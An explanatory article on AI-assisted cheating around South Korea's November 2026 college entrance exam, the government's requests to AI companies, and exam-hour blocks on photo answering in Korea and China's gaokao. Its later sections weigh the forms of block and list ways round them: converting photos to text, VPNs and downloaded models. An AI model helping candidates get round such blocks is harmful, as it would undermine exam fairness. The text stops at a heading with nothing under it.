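# South Korea's request to technology companies over AI cheating in the November 2026 college entrance exam

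## The exam and the cheating scandal that preceded it

The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), which Koreans call Suneung, is South Korea's national college entrance exam, held every November. More than half a million people sat it on 19 November 2026. In the days before, the government asked global technology companies to help it combat cheating with artificial intelligence. President Lee Jae Myung held an emergency meeting on the subject on 17 November, and his government announced the same day that the companies had agreed to cooperate. The immediate cause was a confession two days earlier about a different exam, which licenses tax accountants.

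### What the CSAT decides

The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, a state body, sets the papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) lists the five areas they cover as Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history, and an elective area of social, science or vocational studies. In the mathematics paper, for example, candidates have 100 minutes to answer 30 questions, of which 22 are common to everyone and 8 come from an elective (calculus, geometry, or probability and statistics). They either pick one of five options or write a whole number between 0 and 999. Korean sources label each exam by the academic year that follows it, so they call the November 2026 exam the 2027 CSAT.

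The exam had 554,174 candidates in November 2025. Two days before the 2026 exam, the Associated Press report *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* (Kim, 2026) said more than 550,000 people were expected at around 1,300 sites. *국어 쉬워지고 수학 까다로워… 최대 규모 ‘사탐런’ 변수로* (김 and 이, 2026), published on the evening of the exam, put the number at about 540,000. The difference is probably people who registered but didn't show up.

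In South Korea, the college entrance exam plays a large part in deciding which university a person attends, which in turn strongly affects their job, social standing and even marriage prospects. On exam day, offices and the stock market open late to keep the roads clear for candidates, and aircraft do not take off or land during the English listening test. In 2026, candidates had to be in their rooms by 8:10 a.m., and the first paper began at 8:40.

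The exam also has a reputation for being almost impossible to leak. Question-setters and reviewers go into isolation about 40 days beforehand, without electronic devices or outside contact, and the same secrecy covers printing and distribution. This secrecy protects the questions until candidates open their booklets, but it doesn't prevent cheating with AI, which starts after that.

### The confession of 15 November

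The man who came first in the 2026 tax accountant exam admitted in a YouTube video on 15 November that he had cheated. According to The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026), he said he photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent the pictures to a generative AI tool and checked the answers on a smartphone. He said he had also given the Seoul police a written confession. Ganglani (2026), in *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal*, adds that he admitted using the same method in a separate exam for certified public accountants. The finance ministry said it would move to suspend his qualification, and the law bars anyone who cheats in the tax exam from retaking it for five years.

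People had doubted his marks for months. The exam has two stages, a multiple-choice test in April and an essay test in July. According to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026), he reported scoring 397.5 out of 400 in the first and 663 out of 800 in the second. He had full marks in three of four subjects, including introductory tax law, in which most candidates averaged around 30 out of 100. A Korean newspaper compared the result to running 100 metres in under five seconds.

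The way the case came to light was worrying for the people in charge of the CSAT. The man's marks raised suspicion only after the test, and it took his confession to settle the matter. A candidate with a good but unremarkable score would not have drawn such attention, especially among half a million others. The confession came four days before the CSAT, when the rules, staffing and question papers were already in place. On the Monday, the Hankyoreh newspaper warned in an editorial that AI devices could threaten "the very foundations of the examination system".

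Similar cases had occurred before. In October 2025, at least 40 students at Yonsei University in Seoul used ChatGPT and other AI tools in a midterm test. Ganglani also recalls an older case from Japan, in which an 18-year-old wore smart glasses in a university entrance exam and had recruited tutors to supply the answers. The tutors had to be available during the exam, and any of them might have revealed the cheating. A general-purpose AI service removes the need for accomplices, which is a large part of why the newer method is hard to catch.

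### A chain with three links

In the kind of cheating the tax candidate described, a device in the exam room photographs the question, a phone sends the photo over a network, and an AI service outside the room reads it and returns an answer. Many AI services now answer questions from photos for any user, and students use this feature for ordinary homework. The method fails if any step fails, and a different party is in charge of each step.

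Exam staff decide what candidates may bring into the room, and they can search for cameras and phones as far as the law allows.

Most smart glasses on sale have no mobile connection of their own and reach AI services through a paired phone (Nam, 2026, *Technical hurdles complicate efforts to curb AI cheating*). Miniature cameras can work the same way. Turning off a school's public Wi-Fi therefore doesn't affect the phone's mobile connection, which network operators control. Jamming all radio signals around the exam sites would be more thorough, but the education ministry ruled it out. The Radio Waves Act allows jamming only in narrow cases, such as presidential security and military operations, and the ministry added that jamming could disrupt communications near the sites and hinder emergency services.

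Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said at a press conference on 17 November that the AI companies control the answer, because a user of one of the big services has to send the picture to the company's cloud for the AI to analyse (transcribed in 안 and 서, 2026, *수능 시험장 전파 차단 불가능⋯스마트폰 원천 분리*). The company could therefore refuse to answer during the exam or look through its records afterwards. Schools and phone networks can do neither, which is why the government turned to the technology companies.

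However, the third link also has a gap. Some capable AI models are free to download, and someone who runs one on their own computer can ask it questions without using the developer's service. Cooperation from the large providers covers the easiest and probably most common route, but not every route.

### How well AI models do on the papers

The fear had a basis, because AI models do better on the CSAT than nearly all candidates. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, describes a test that a university student ran on the November 2026 papers as soon as the questions and answers were public. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 438. The best Korean model, LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.5, scored 414.7,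 and most of the points it lost were in the social and science electives.

These totals are not exactly comparable to a candidate's, because the models took every elective and the student averaged the results to get a mark out of 450. The models had no search engine or calculator. The student gave them the questions as typed text, with images only for figures and graphs, an advantage that someone cheating in an exam room would not have.

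That advantage used to matter. Pyeon and colleagues at Chungnam National University gave 24 models the November 2025 mathematics exam within hours of its release, in several formats. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored a perfect 100, but only with certain combinations of language and format. The models consistently did better with typed text than with pictures of the same questions.

A year later the handicap had shrunk, at least for the best models. Jung (2026), in the Korea Times report *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, describes a trial in which a reporter uploaded the 2026 papers as PDFs and asked for the answers. When the formulas came through garbled, Claude Opus 5.5, on a paid plan, converted the pages to images and solved the questions from those. It got all 74 right, 28 in English reading and 46 in mathematics, and later estimated that this had taken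 less than five minutes. Free services did less well. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered 71 correctly and left two blank because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right in about ten seconds but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Jung notes that settings and timing varied too much for a fair ranking of the three.

Neither test used pictures from a concealed camera, which are harder to read than a clean PDF. The tax exam itself is the nearest thing to evidence on that point. If the confession is accurate, the AI tools available in April 2026 could answer a multiple-choice paper almost perfectly from hidden-camera pictures.

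### Going ahead on 19 November

Some lawmakers wanted to postpone the CSAT until better safeguards were ready. Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin refused on 16 November, saying that a delay would disrupt students even more. The next day the vice minister, Choi Eun-ok, explained the decision further and acknowledged that the ministry had considered a delay. The question-setters were in isolation with their work finished, the papers had almost reached the schools, and a postponement could have lasted one or two weeks at most. She argued that any improvements the ministry could make in that time would not make up for the confusion among candidates and the damage to the university admissions timetable. Her argument is reasonable, but it depends on how late the concerns arose and does little to show whether the safeguards were adequate.

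To tighten security in the exam room itself, the government sent 8,400 additional supervisors. Candidates who wore glasses had to put them on the desk for inspection, and proctors covered shirt buttons with stickers in case one hid a camera. Each site had metal detectors, but staff reserved them for suspicious cases because lunch boxes and keys would set them off constantly, and the vice minister said that searching bags or bodies needs a basis in law. The most unusual measure was an emergency text message that phone owners cannot switch off, a type normally reserved for events such as large earthquakes or war. It makes nearly every mobile phone in the country buzz for about ten seconds, including any that a candidate has failed to hand in. Officials planned to send it between 8:25 and 8:30, before the first paper, and 김 and 이 counted three such alerts during the exam. The government also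 proposed lengthening the ban for cheating from one year to ten.

Few people close to the exam thought this would catch everyone who cheated. Choi Kyo-jin had said he was confident that proctors could recognise smart glasses, which tend to have thick frames. But he also told the public that he could not guarantee the detection of all AI-assisted cheating (Park, 2026, *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears*). Teachers doubted they could spot it, and *'How could we possibly detect them?'* (Park, 2026) reports that they worried about complaints from candidates they searched. Candidates complained that the rules changed from one day to the next. One who owned ordinary horn-rimmed glasses feared that a proctor would mistake them for smart glasses.

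The education ministry later counted 111 detected cases of cheating that involved electronic devices. According to *"알려지면 괜한 의심 받을라"…수능 가채점 만점자들 신원 공개 꺼려* (박, 2026), the emergency message exposed 54 of them, and other methods, such as detecting Wi-Fi signals, exposed 52. In the remaining five, staff caught a candidate using a device during the exam. Under the rules, keeping a phone counts as cheating even if the candidate never touches it, so the first 106 cases show that candidates had forbidden devices, not that they used AI. The breakdown does not show whether any of the other five involved an AI service.

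Suspicion spread even to people with no evidence against them. At least three candidates appear to have earned full marks, based on their own marking before the official results on 11 December. In earlier years such students became minor celebrities, and newspapers asked them how they had studied. In 2026 they and their parents preferred to stay anonymous, apparently because they feared people would assume an AI had done the work.

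## What the president and ministers asked, and of which companies

President Lee gave instructions to his own officials, while ministers dealt with the technology companies. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced the companies' help on the afternoon of 17 November, a few hours before Lee's emergency meeting. Neither named a company. The next day a spokesperson for the ruling party said there were four companies but did not name them either.

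### Monday 16 November

Han called the ministries together on the morning after the tax candidate's confession. She promised to mobilise "all national capabilities" against AI cheating and set up a cross-ministry emergency response team, according to The Korea Herald's *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating* (2026). Before anyone had announced help from technology companies, she also told officials to use objective data to investigate any "abnormal signs" that came up after the exam, and to take precautions in other state exams.

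A direct public appeal to AI companies came that day from outside the government. Kang Sung-tae, an educator with a large YouTube following, asked companies behind services "such as ChatGPT and Claude" not to answer when someone sent a photo of an exam paper during exam hours. He said he felt like contacting the firms himself, or even Sam Altman or Elon Musk, according to 박 (2026), in *'공부의 신' 강성태 "AI 기업들, 수능날 문제풀이 기능 막아달라"*. The government's announcement the next day was not about blocking answers during exam hours.

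### The announcement on the afternoon of the 17th

Han addressed the nation from the government complex in Seoul. At 3:09 p.m. the news site iNews24 reported the part about technology companies in a one-line news flash, 안 (2026), *정부, 글로벌 빅테크와 협력⋯시험지 AI 정답 확인 의혹 사후조사*. The flash already described the cooperation as an investigation after the exam.

문 (2026), in *李, 필리핀 현지서 '수능 비상 점검' 화상 회의 주재*, quotes Han as saying that, through cooperation with global big tech companies, there would be active help "when a later inquiry or investigation is requested" in cases of suspected lawbreaking. Her example was a person suspected of capturing the exam paper as an image and checking the answers with AI. The Korean sentence has no subject, so it is unclear exactly who had agreed. The help would depend on someone already suspecting an offence and the authorities then asking for it.

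Han spent more of the address on penalties. She said the government would talk to the National Assembly at once about applying the longer ban to cheating in this year's exam. In serious cases, such as those involving smart devices, it would also file criminal complaints for obstructing official duties by deception, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. A reporting centre on the education ministry's website would keep taking tips after the exam.

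### What Bae said the companies had agreed to

Bae gave the fullest official account of the agreement in the question session that followed, which 안 and 서 transcribed. A reporter asked whether foreign companies could give records to Korean investigators or education authorities. Bae answered that the companies had agreed to cooperate actively, "limited to this CSAT", and that this included connection records and whether someone had used AI. Bae's answer covered the companies' willingness to cooperate, but not whether the law in Korea or in their home countries would allow it.

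Another reporter asked about blocking AI answers in advance. Bae said it would not be easy to build a filter for South Korea alone, but that if the authorities could identify a cheater, they could review the relevant records and act. He said the government and the companies had not agreed on everything, but the companies would cooperate actively when asked.

This promise covers only one sitting of one exam, and it is useful only once the authorities have a suspect. Connection records and confirmation of AI use could show that a candidate's account was active at 9:15 on exam morning, but investigators would need conversation content to show that the candidate had sent in question 22 of the Korean paper. Bae may have meant to include that content in "relevant records", but he did not say so.

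On 22 November, 손 (2026) reported in *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속…지난해 수능까지 조사 확대* that the government was extending its investigation beyond the single exam to the previous year's CSAT. Bae gives no indication that the companies had agreed to help with the earlier exam.

Han spoke again at the end of the session. She said the government had reviewed the technical options with phone companies and overseas platforms, but the whole population uses these services, and the parties disagreed about applying measures to them immediately. The current measures were the result, she said. She added that the overseas platforms had agreed to cooperate actively, that discussions at headquarters level were under way, and that the government would keep looking for stronger measures and asking for help with them.

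Han did not say which companies had objected, or to what, but her account suggests that the government had wanted more than it got. It also leaves some doubt about who made the promise. If headquarters were still discussing the matter, the agreement may have come from the companies' Korean offices, which may or may not have the power to release records held abroad.

### Lee's meeting from Manila

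Lee was in the Philippines for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders and held his emergency meeting by video at 7:30 p.m. Korean time. Han, Bae, the education and interior ministers, and presidential staff took part, but no companies did.

*李, AI 부정에 "처벌 수위 지금까지와 차원이 달라…반드시 잡는다"* (김, 2026) gives the longest account of what the president told officials. He called the CSAT a ladder of opportunity and a symbol of fairness, and asked them to fix any gaps in the measures that Han had announced. He said they needed a lasting solution because the problem would return next year and the year after. He also wanted the public to understand that cheating with advanced technology leaves data behind, so the authorities can find it. He thought making this widely known would itself deter people.

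Deterrence was a sensible aim two days before the exam, when there was little time to build anything new. Lee said that cheaters could and would be caught because records remain. His science minister, Bae, had been less confident that afternoon, saying that the records would help if the authorities could first identify the cheater.

Lee's most demanding instruction was to check every case in which someone photographed the exam paper and uploaded the image to AI during exam hours, an order 김 (2026) reported in *李대통령 "수능 중 문제지 촬영해 AI에 올린 사례 전수조사"…신고 포상 1억 검토*. He gave it to officials, who could not carry it out without the companies. To find every such image, a company would have to search the uploads of all its users in those hours, including millions who had nothing to do with the exam. That is much more than the companies had reportedly agreed to do. Under the agreement that Bae described,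 they would look up people whom the authorities already suspected.

In practice the government seems to have followed Bae's version. On the morning of the exam, the news agency Newsis (2026) reported in *"시험장 빠져나가면 끝? AI 기록은 안 지워진다"…AI커닝 사후 추적 칼 빼든 정부* that the authorities would start from a tip-off, an odd result or some other specific ground for suspicion, rather than go through every candidate's AI records at once.

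서울신문's *李대통령 “수능 부정 신고 1억 이상 포상 검토”…빅테크 자료 제출 의무화 추진* (2026) reports two more instructions from Lee. He asked for a law requiring big tech companies to submit data, which was the beginning of the disclosure duty. He also told officials to look into a reward of at least 100 million won for reporting cheating with advanced electronic equipment.

### The date of the order

Reports differ on when Lee gave the order on exam images. Newsis dated the Manila meeting to 18 November, the same day the ruling party met with the government, and described the party's announcements as a response to the Manila meeting.

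The meeting took place on the 17th. Lee's office announced it that afternoon, and three Korean outlets published his remarks, including the order about images, between 9:22 and 9:43 p.m. He is unlikely to have held it from Manila a day later, because a photograph published with 곽 (2026), *李대통령 "수능 부정행위 철저히 차단…끝까지 추적"*, shows him boarding his plane there for China on the 17th.

Han and Bae announced the agreement more than four hours before Lee's meeting began, so the companies could not have been responding to his order. They had accepted the ministers' narrower request.

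### The reward and the prison warning

After the meeting, Lee told the public on X that the government planned to pay more than 100 million won (about $75,000) for each confirmed report of cheating with advanced gadgets, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026). He told would-be cheaters not to ruin their lives "by needlessly gambling on a stroke of luck".

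The post made the reward sound closer to ready than it was. In the meeting, Lee had asked officials to look into it, and the next day the ruling party was still saying it would actively review the idea, so someone who saw a classmate cheat on the 19th had no guarantee of the money.

Lee also warned on X that asking an AI for answers and submitting them amounts to obstruction of official duties or of business, punishable by up to five years in prison. Han had given the same maximum sentence that afternoon. Newsis dates both the post and the Manila meeting to the 18th, but it has the meeting a day late, so the 17th is more likely for both. Both warnings concerned people who cheat, and neither Lee nor Han threatened the companies with a penalty.

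### The ruling party's four companies

Han met the leaders of the ruling Democratic Party at the National Assembly on the morning of the 18th. She acknowledged public doubts that the measures would work and concerns that they would only make candidates more anxious. The two sides agreed to pursue the disclosure duty that Lee had proposed.

Afterwards Park Sung-joon, the party's chief spokesperson, gave the only figure for the number of companies involved. He said four big tech companies had replied that they would cooperate actively if asked for data, according to *수능 D-1, 'AI 부정행위' 대응 총력전 …고위당정 추가 개최* (한, 2026). In Newsis's fuller quotation, he said he understood them to be four large companies, and that reporters could assume they were the four people would normally expect.

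Park was repeating what he had heard, and he speaks for a party, not for the ministry that had been talking to the companies. His hint is also not enough to identify the four companies, because the four largest technology companies are probably not the same as the four most popular chatbot providers, and he did not say which he meant. He also did not say whether the four were all of the "global big tech companies" in Han's address or only some of them.

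Lim Ki-geun, the minister for government policy coordination, was more cautious at the same briefing. He said the AI companies basically agreed that people should not use AI for this kind of illegal act. That agreement does not commit the companies to handing over records.

### Whether Lee appealed to the companies himself

There is no known direct appeal from Lee to technology companies from 16 to 18 November. In Manila he spoke to officials, and on X that night he addressed people who might cheat or report cheating. He posted again on the 18th to encourage the candidates and promise that the government would pursue cheating after the exam. As 곽 reports it, that post did not address companies.

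Lee came closest to making a request of companies on 20 November, the day after the exam. *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system* (Yi, 2026) reports that he urged public agencies and private companies to develop ways of detecting and preventing AI cheating. His Korean remarks, as quoted in *李 "AI 악용 부정행위 중대 범죄…국가시험제도 전면 개편"* (문, 2026), are less pointed. He used a single common word for the public and private sectors, and asked them to work together quickly on detection technology, exam supervision and penalties. He was speaking to his own aides and named no company. His call was for a joint effort on future exams, and it came too late to be part of the request about this one.

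### Which companies, and what they replied

Google and OpenAI are the companies most closely linked to the request, but the link is weak. Newsis wrote that the government would seek help from operators of global AI services "such as Google or OpenAI", but the reporter chose those examples and did not attribute them to an official. Kang's video also names Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but he was making his own appeal.

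A company's own statement would be better evidence of what it promised, but the main reports of the announcements, by 문, 안 and 서, and 한, quote none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver or Kakao. The companies may have answered other journalists, or only the ministry. The public account of what they promised therefore comes from the officials who asked them.

| Company | Who connected it with the request | Reply |
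|---|---|---|
| Google | Newsis, as an example | No company statement quoted |
| OpenAI | Newsis, as an example; Kang separately asked for a block on ChatGPT | No company statement quoted |
| Anthropic | No official; Kang separately asked for a block on Claude | No company statement quoted |
| Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Kakao | Nobody in these reports | No company statement quoted |
| Four unnamed "big tech" companies | Park, the ruling party's spokesperson | Would cooperate if asked for data, according to Park |

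Han and Bae spoke of "global" companies, and Han also of "overseas" platforms, terms that do not naturally describe Naver and Kakao, the two large Korean internet companies. The government may have approached them separately, or may have thought it unnecessary because Korean authorities can deal with a Korean company more easily than with one in California.

On the 16th, before the announcement, some people in the AI industry anonymously told the press that blocking exam questions would be difficult in practice (최, 2026, *연이은 부정행위 AI업계도 '난감'..."커닝 차단 기능, 현실적으로 어려워"*). One of them saw a longer-term role for AI providers, who would restrict answers within limits agreed with exam authorities. The authorities would set the rules, supervise the room and judge the evidence. 최 does not say where that person works, so the comment cannot be treated as a reply from any of the four companies.

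Without the companies' names, candidates, parents and universities cannot tell whether the promise covers the AI service that a particular person might have used. People outside the talks also cannot confirm with the companies that they made it.

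## Switching off AI answers during exam hours

The help that Han and Bae announced would come only after the exam, once the authorities had a suspect, so it would not stop a candidate from copying an answer from an AI service during the exam. An exam-hours block would prevent this by having AI companies switch off photo answering or refuse exam questions while candidates are sitting the exam. China's main AI services did this during the national college entrance exam, the gaokao, in 2025 and 2026. South Korea's government did not get the global companies to do it for the CSAT, although two Korean companies planned to suspend picture uploads.

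### Three forms of block

The least selective form is an image switch-off, in which the company disables all picture uploads for set hours. The company doesn't have to inspect any pictures, but it needs the exam timetable and, to limit the block to one country, a way to tell where each user is. The switch-off blocks everyone, including a shopper who wants a label translated, an accountant with a scanned invoice and a blind person who uses AI to describe what is in front of them.

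An exam-paper filter leaves uploads on but refuses pictures that look like an exam paper. The company has to know what a CSAT page looks like, and its software has to check every picture before the model answers. Far fewer people would notice, and those who did would mostly be students, because mock exams and books of past papers copy the layout of the real exam. A filter could not distinguish a student's study photos from a cheat's. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) describes a typical user, a final-year student in Tianjin who uploads photos of questions she got wrong so that an AI tool can explain them and write similar ones.

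Question matching is more precise because the software refuses to answer only when an upload matches an actual exam question. It too has to inspect every upload, and the company needs a copy of the questions, which is awkward for an exam that depends on keeping them secret. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation could send each paper to the companies when candidates open it, but the companies would then have only minutes to load it before the first uploads arrived.

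Matching would stop very few honest users, because nobody outside the exam rooms should have the questions when a session starts. The main exceptions would be teachers and journalists who want to work through a paper as soon as its session ends. Matching might also stop some students whose practice material is very close to a real question, since the CSAT draws on study books from the public broadcaster EBS.

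### Kang's case for a block

Kang Sung-tae argued for a block in his video of 16 November, three days before the exam. According to 박's report on the video, he said that the answers cheats use mostly come from AI servers outside the exam room, and that AI companies could restrict answers during exam hours without much technical difficulty.

Kang proposed the block as something the companies could do at once, when there was little time for other measures. Several well-known private tutors were calling for the exam to be postponed. Kang said he would have liked to join them, but a delay of a week or so would not leave enough time to obtain new anti-cheating equipment and would only wear down the candidates. A block needs no equipment at the exam sites. A handful of companies would each make one change that applied at every site, whether or not the proctors could spot a camera in a shirt button.

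The argument is good, and unlike the help the government obtained, a block also works without anyone having to identify the cheat. But Kang conflated two kinds of block. He asked companies not to answer when someone sent a photo of an exam paper, which requires a filter or question matching. The technically easy kind turns a function off when the first paper begins and on again when the last one ends.

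### Bae's answer

When a reporter put much the same idea to Bae on the 17th, he said that a filter for South Korea alone would not be easy, but accounts differ on why. In the transcript by 안 and 서, the difficulty was tuning a model or making the filter, while in Newsis's quotation it was demanding such a thing of global AI companies.

If the problem is that the filter is hard to build, the companies could have one ready for November 2027. If it is that South Korea has little leverage over companies based abroad, another year may not help. Han said in the same session that the parties disagreed about applying measures at once to services the whole population uses, which fits the second explanation better.

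Bae's answer also left out the simplest option, an image switch-off. It avoids the time and unpredictable side effects of training a model to decline CSAT questions, and the testing needed for a filter that recognises exam pages. AI companies routinely release features in some countries before others, so they must have some means of turning a feature off for one country. The objection is how many people it would inconvenience, which Han's remark hints at. Neither Han nor Bae said whether the government had asked for a switch-off.

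Newsis went further than either of them, reporting that a block on image uploads like China's had turned out to be impossible in South Korea. Bae's remarks don't support "impossible", and it is more accurate to say that a block would not be easy with two days to go.

### The industry's objections

In 최's article on the 16th, anonymous people in the AI industry had given their own reasons. They said a model cannot tell from a question alone whether the person asking is doing something illegal. To catch exam questions, a service would have to examine users' messages in real time, which could amount to constantly collecting and monitoring personal data. If the exam body supplied its questions, a company could check uploads against them, but the comparison would be less accurate if someone photographed only part of a page or passed the question on by voice. Refusing everything that resembles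 an exam question would also interfere with ordinary study, because the same questions can appear in workbooks.

These objections do not count equally against every form of block.

| Objection | Image switch-off | Exam-paper filter | Question matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring | Does not apply, since nothing inspects the pictures | Applies, but only during exam hours | Applies, but only during exam hours |
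| Partial photos | Does not apply | Serious, since one cropped question looks like homework | Moderate, since a whole question may still match but a lone diagram may not |
| Spoken questions | Get past it | Get past it | May match once the service turns speech into text |
| Ordinary study | Stops all study with pictures for those hours | Stops practice on past and mock papers | Hardly applies |

The monitoring objection is weaker than it seems, because an AI service already has to process every picture it receives to answer, and an automatic check need not store anything new. The privacy risk grows if the company keeps a list of the users whose pictures triggered the check. A block can work without such a list, although the list would be very useful to investigators.

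A proctor would soon notice a candidate reading a question aloud in a silent exam room, so spoken questions would more plausibly come from an accomplice outside who receives a picture of the question and reads it to the AI service. A hidden microphone could also pick up the English listening test, though the candidate would still need to get the printed answer options to the service.

Disruption to ordinary study is the most serious of the four problems, but how serious depends on how long the block lasts. The CSAT takes one day a year. A student who could not upload a worksheet between breakfast and late afternoon on 19 November would lose very little, and could still type the question. The industry's objection would be much stronger against a permanent filter or a block for every important test. *AI 시험 커닝, 막아도 우회"…빅테크 차단 한계, 삼성·SK 감독 강화* (서 and 심, 2026) reported that concern about AI cheating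 had already spread to the online aptitude tests that Samsung and SK use in hiring. If AI companies switched off picture uploads for each of these, for the tax accountant exam and for every other licensing test, the interruptions would soon become frequent.

서 and 심's headline also raises a problem missing from the other objections, that people can get round a block. Many phones can read the text in a photo on their own, so a simple app could send a question as text, which an image switch-off would not catch. The AI might even do better, since models tend to score higher on typed questions. Mathematics is harder to convert because formulas and graphs often come out garbled. A candidate could also use a virtual private network, which makes a phone in Seoul appear to be in another country, or send the pictures to a downloaded model on a computer at home.

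But each of these workarounds takes preparation, and candidates could not test them against the real block beforehand. Someone who discovered at 8:45 that their usual app had stopped answering would have little chance of fixing the problem with a proctor watching. The tax candidate described no such workaround in his confession, and a switch-off at the service he used would probably have stopped him. The block may still stop most would-be cheaters, even if determined ones can evade it.

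### Upstage and Pickle

Two Korean AI companies decided to restrict their services without waiting for an agreement. Edaily's *업스테이지·피클, 수능날 AI 사진 입력 막는다* (2026), published shortly after 1 a.m. on the day of the exam, reported that Upstage, which develops its own language models, and Pickle would suspend image input during exam hours. The companies said they wanted to prevent people from photographing the paper and checking answers with AI. Bae's answer had not addressed switching off image input.

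It is unclear whether the government was involved in the suspension. Edaily attributed the news to the IT industry, not to a ministry, and neither Han nor Bae mentioned a suspension when they set out their measures two days earlier. The companies may well have acted on their own initiative. The article appeared more than seven hours before the first paper began, so it describes only what was planned.

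The two suspensions probably made little difference to cheating, because a candidate could use another service that still accepted pictures. The leading American services were also better known and, in the test that ZDNet Korea described, did better on the exam.

The suspensions are more useful as a demonstration. In the four days between the tax candidate's confession and the exam, two companies decided to turn off image input and scheduled the change. That supports Kang's claim that a timed limit is technically easy, at least for a company whose users are mainly in South Korea. A global company would also have to separate Korean users from everyone else. The first CSAT paper starts at 8:40 a.m. in Seoul, which is 6:40 p.m. the previous day in New York, when students there are doing their homework.

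### What Chinese services do during the gaokao

The gaokao is far larger than the CSAT, with 12.9 million people registered in 2026. The restrictions on AI services date back to at least 2025. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, cites a local newspaper's June 2025 report that users of Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, could not get it to summarise a picture. It replied that the function was unavailable during gaokao hours. Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had similar restrictions that year.

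The national gaokao papers fell on 7 and 8 June in 2026. 邢 (2026) said in *高考AI“限时静音”背后*, a commentary on a state-run news site, that Doubao, Yuanbao and other leading services had together shut off three functions for limited hours: recognising photographed questions, solving exam questions and writing essays. Blocking essay writing goes beyond blocking photo answering, because a candidate could request an essay for the Chinese paper by sending just the topic.

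On the first morning, two journalists tested the services outside an exam site in Shenzhen (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！*). At 8:30 they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock gaokao paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed during exam hours to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, it replied only that the image did not qualify and the upload had failed. Once the exam had begun, they sent the screenshot to Yuanbao, DeepSeek and Qwen, the assistant of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and all three refused.

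The Doubao message suggests that its block lasted for hours at a time and lifted between papers. The trial also confirms the industry's point about ordinary study, because the picture was of a practice paper that anyone might have been using to revise. It is less clear which form of block each company used. Some services replied that a function was closed, which sounds like a switch-off, while others replied that they could not answer "this content", which sounds like a filter. The journalists could have told the two apart by sending a picture unrelated to the exam, but they used the same mock paper throughout.

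### Who gave the instruction

Chinese accounts differ on whether the companies volunteered. 邢 called the restrictions a form of technical self-discipline. In *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！*, a radio commentary from Shandong province, 张 and 林 (2026) described an industry consensus and stressed that the restrictions were not a blanket ban on AI.

The companies' own replies sound less spontaneous. China Youth Daily's *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”？豆包、元宝等回应* (2026) reports what several of them told a reporter on 26 May, twelve days before the exam. Doubao's customer service said that the app would work normally except for photo answering and that it had not yet received notice. A manager at the search company Baidu had not received notice of any limits on its Wenxin assistant either. An employee of iFlytek, which makes speech and education software, had no firm information but thought that every large model would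 probably face restrictions.

Customer service staff who are waiting for notice could be expecting it from a ministry or just from their own head office, since they would not normally hear from a regulator directly. None of these reports names an order or the body that issued one. Shan mentions an action plan on AI in education, published by the education ministry and other departments in April, two months before the gaokao, which requires AI applications to be safe, trustworthy and controllable. A company that read the plan then would hardly need a separate instruction to know what the government wanted.

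### Whether the Chinese blocks reduce cheating

There is good evidence that the blocks operate, but these accounts contain no evidence that the blocks reduce cheating. If cheating fell in 2026, it would be hard to tell whether the blocks were responsible, because China tightened several other security measures at the same time. The education ministry warned that bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the exam room counts as cheating even if the device is off, and several provinces ordered strict checks on glasses at the door. According to a notice at the Shenzhen site, an AI system was monitoring the exam rooms for violations in real time.

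Shan quotes a more ambitious justification from Xie Yongjiang, a specialist in internet law at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Xie said AI could magnify the smallest loophole in an exam without limit, and that restricting its answers would rule out AI-assisted cheating and ensure "absolute fairness". His reasoning about loopholes is sound, but the block has one too, because anyone can download a Kimi or DeepSeek model and avoid the restrictions in the companies' apps.

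### Why South Korea could not simply copy China

The largest difference is where the services come from. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China, so most people there use Chinese products, and the companies behind them depend on the Chinese government's goodwill. When those companies act together, a candidate has few convenient alternatives. In South Korea, the popular services include American ones run from California. The government can ask them for help, as it did, but a block achieves little when only domestic companies take part, as the example of Upstage and Pickle shows.

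Blocking is also simpler for the Chinese companies because most people who use Doubao or Yuanbao are in China. They can apply a block to everyone during exam hours without disturbing many users elsewhere. A global service would have to sort its users by location, and would block some people outside South Korea and miss some inside it. If it switched off picture features for half a million Korean candidates, other countries with national exams could reasonably ask for the same, and the company would have to schedule blocks for much of the world. Bae's phrase about a filter "for South Korea alone" probably reflects this concern.

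South Korea's government also had less time to prepare. By May 2026 the Chinese companies had already been through at least one gaokao with restrictions, and the press was asking about the next, but South Korea's government started from scratch on the Monday before a Thursday exam. Unlike the other differences, this one will have disappeared by November 2027. Talks with the overseas platforms' headquarters were continuing on November 17, so a block may still be possible.

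The person who told 최 that AI providers could restrict answers by agreement with exam authorities also wanted makers of devices such as smart glasses to provide a way to check or restrict filming, recording and outside connections. That would help with downloaded models, which no AI company can switch off, because a candidate using one still needs a camera.

### Hidden instructions in the exam paper

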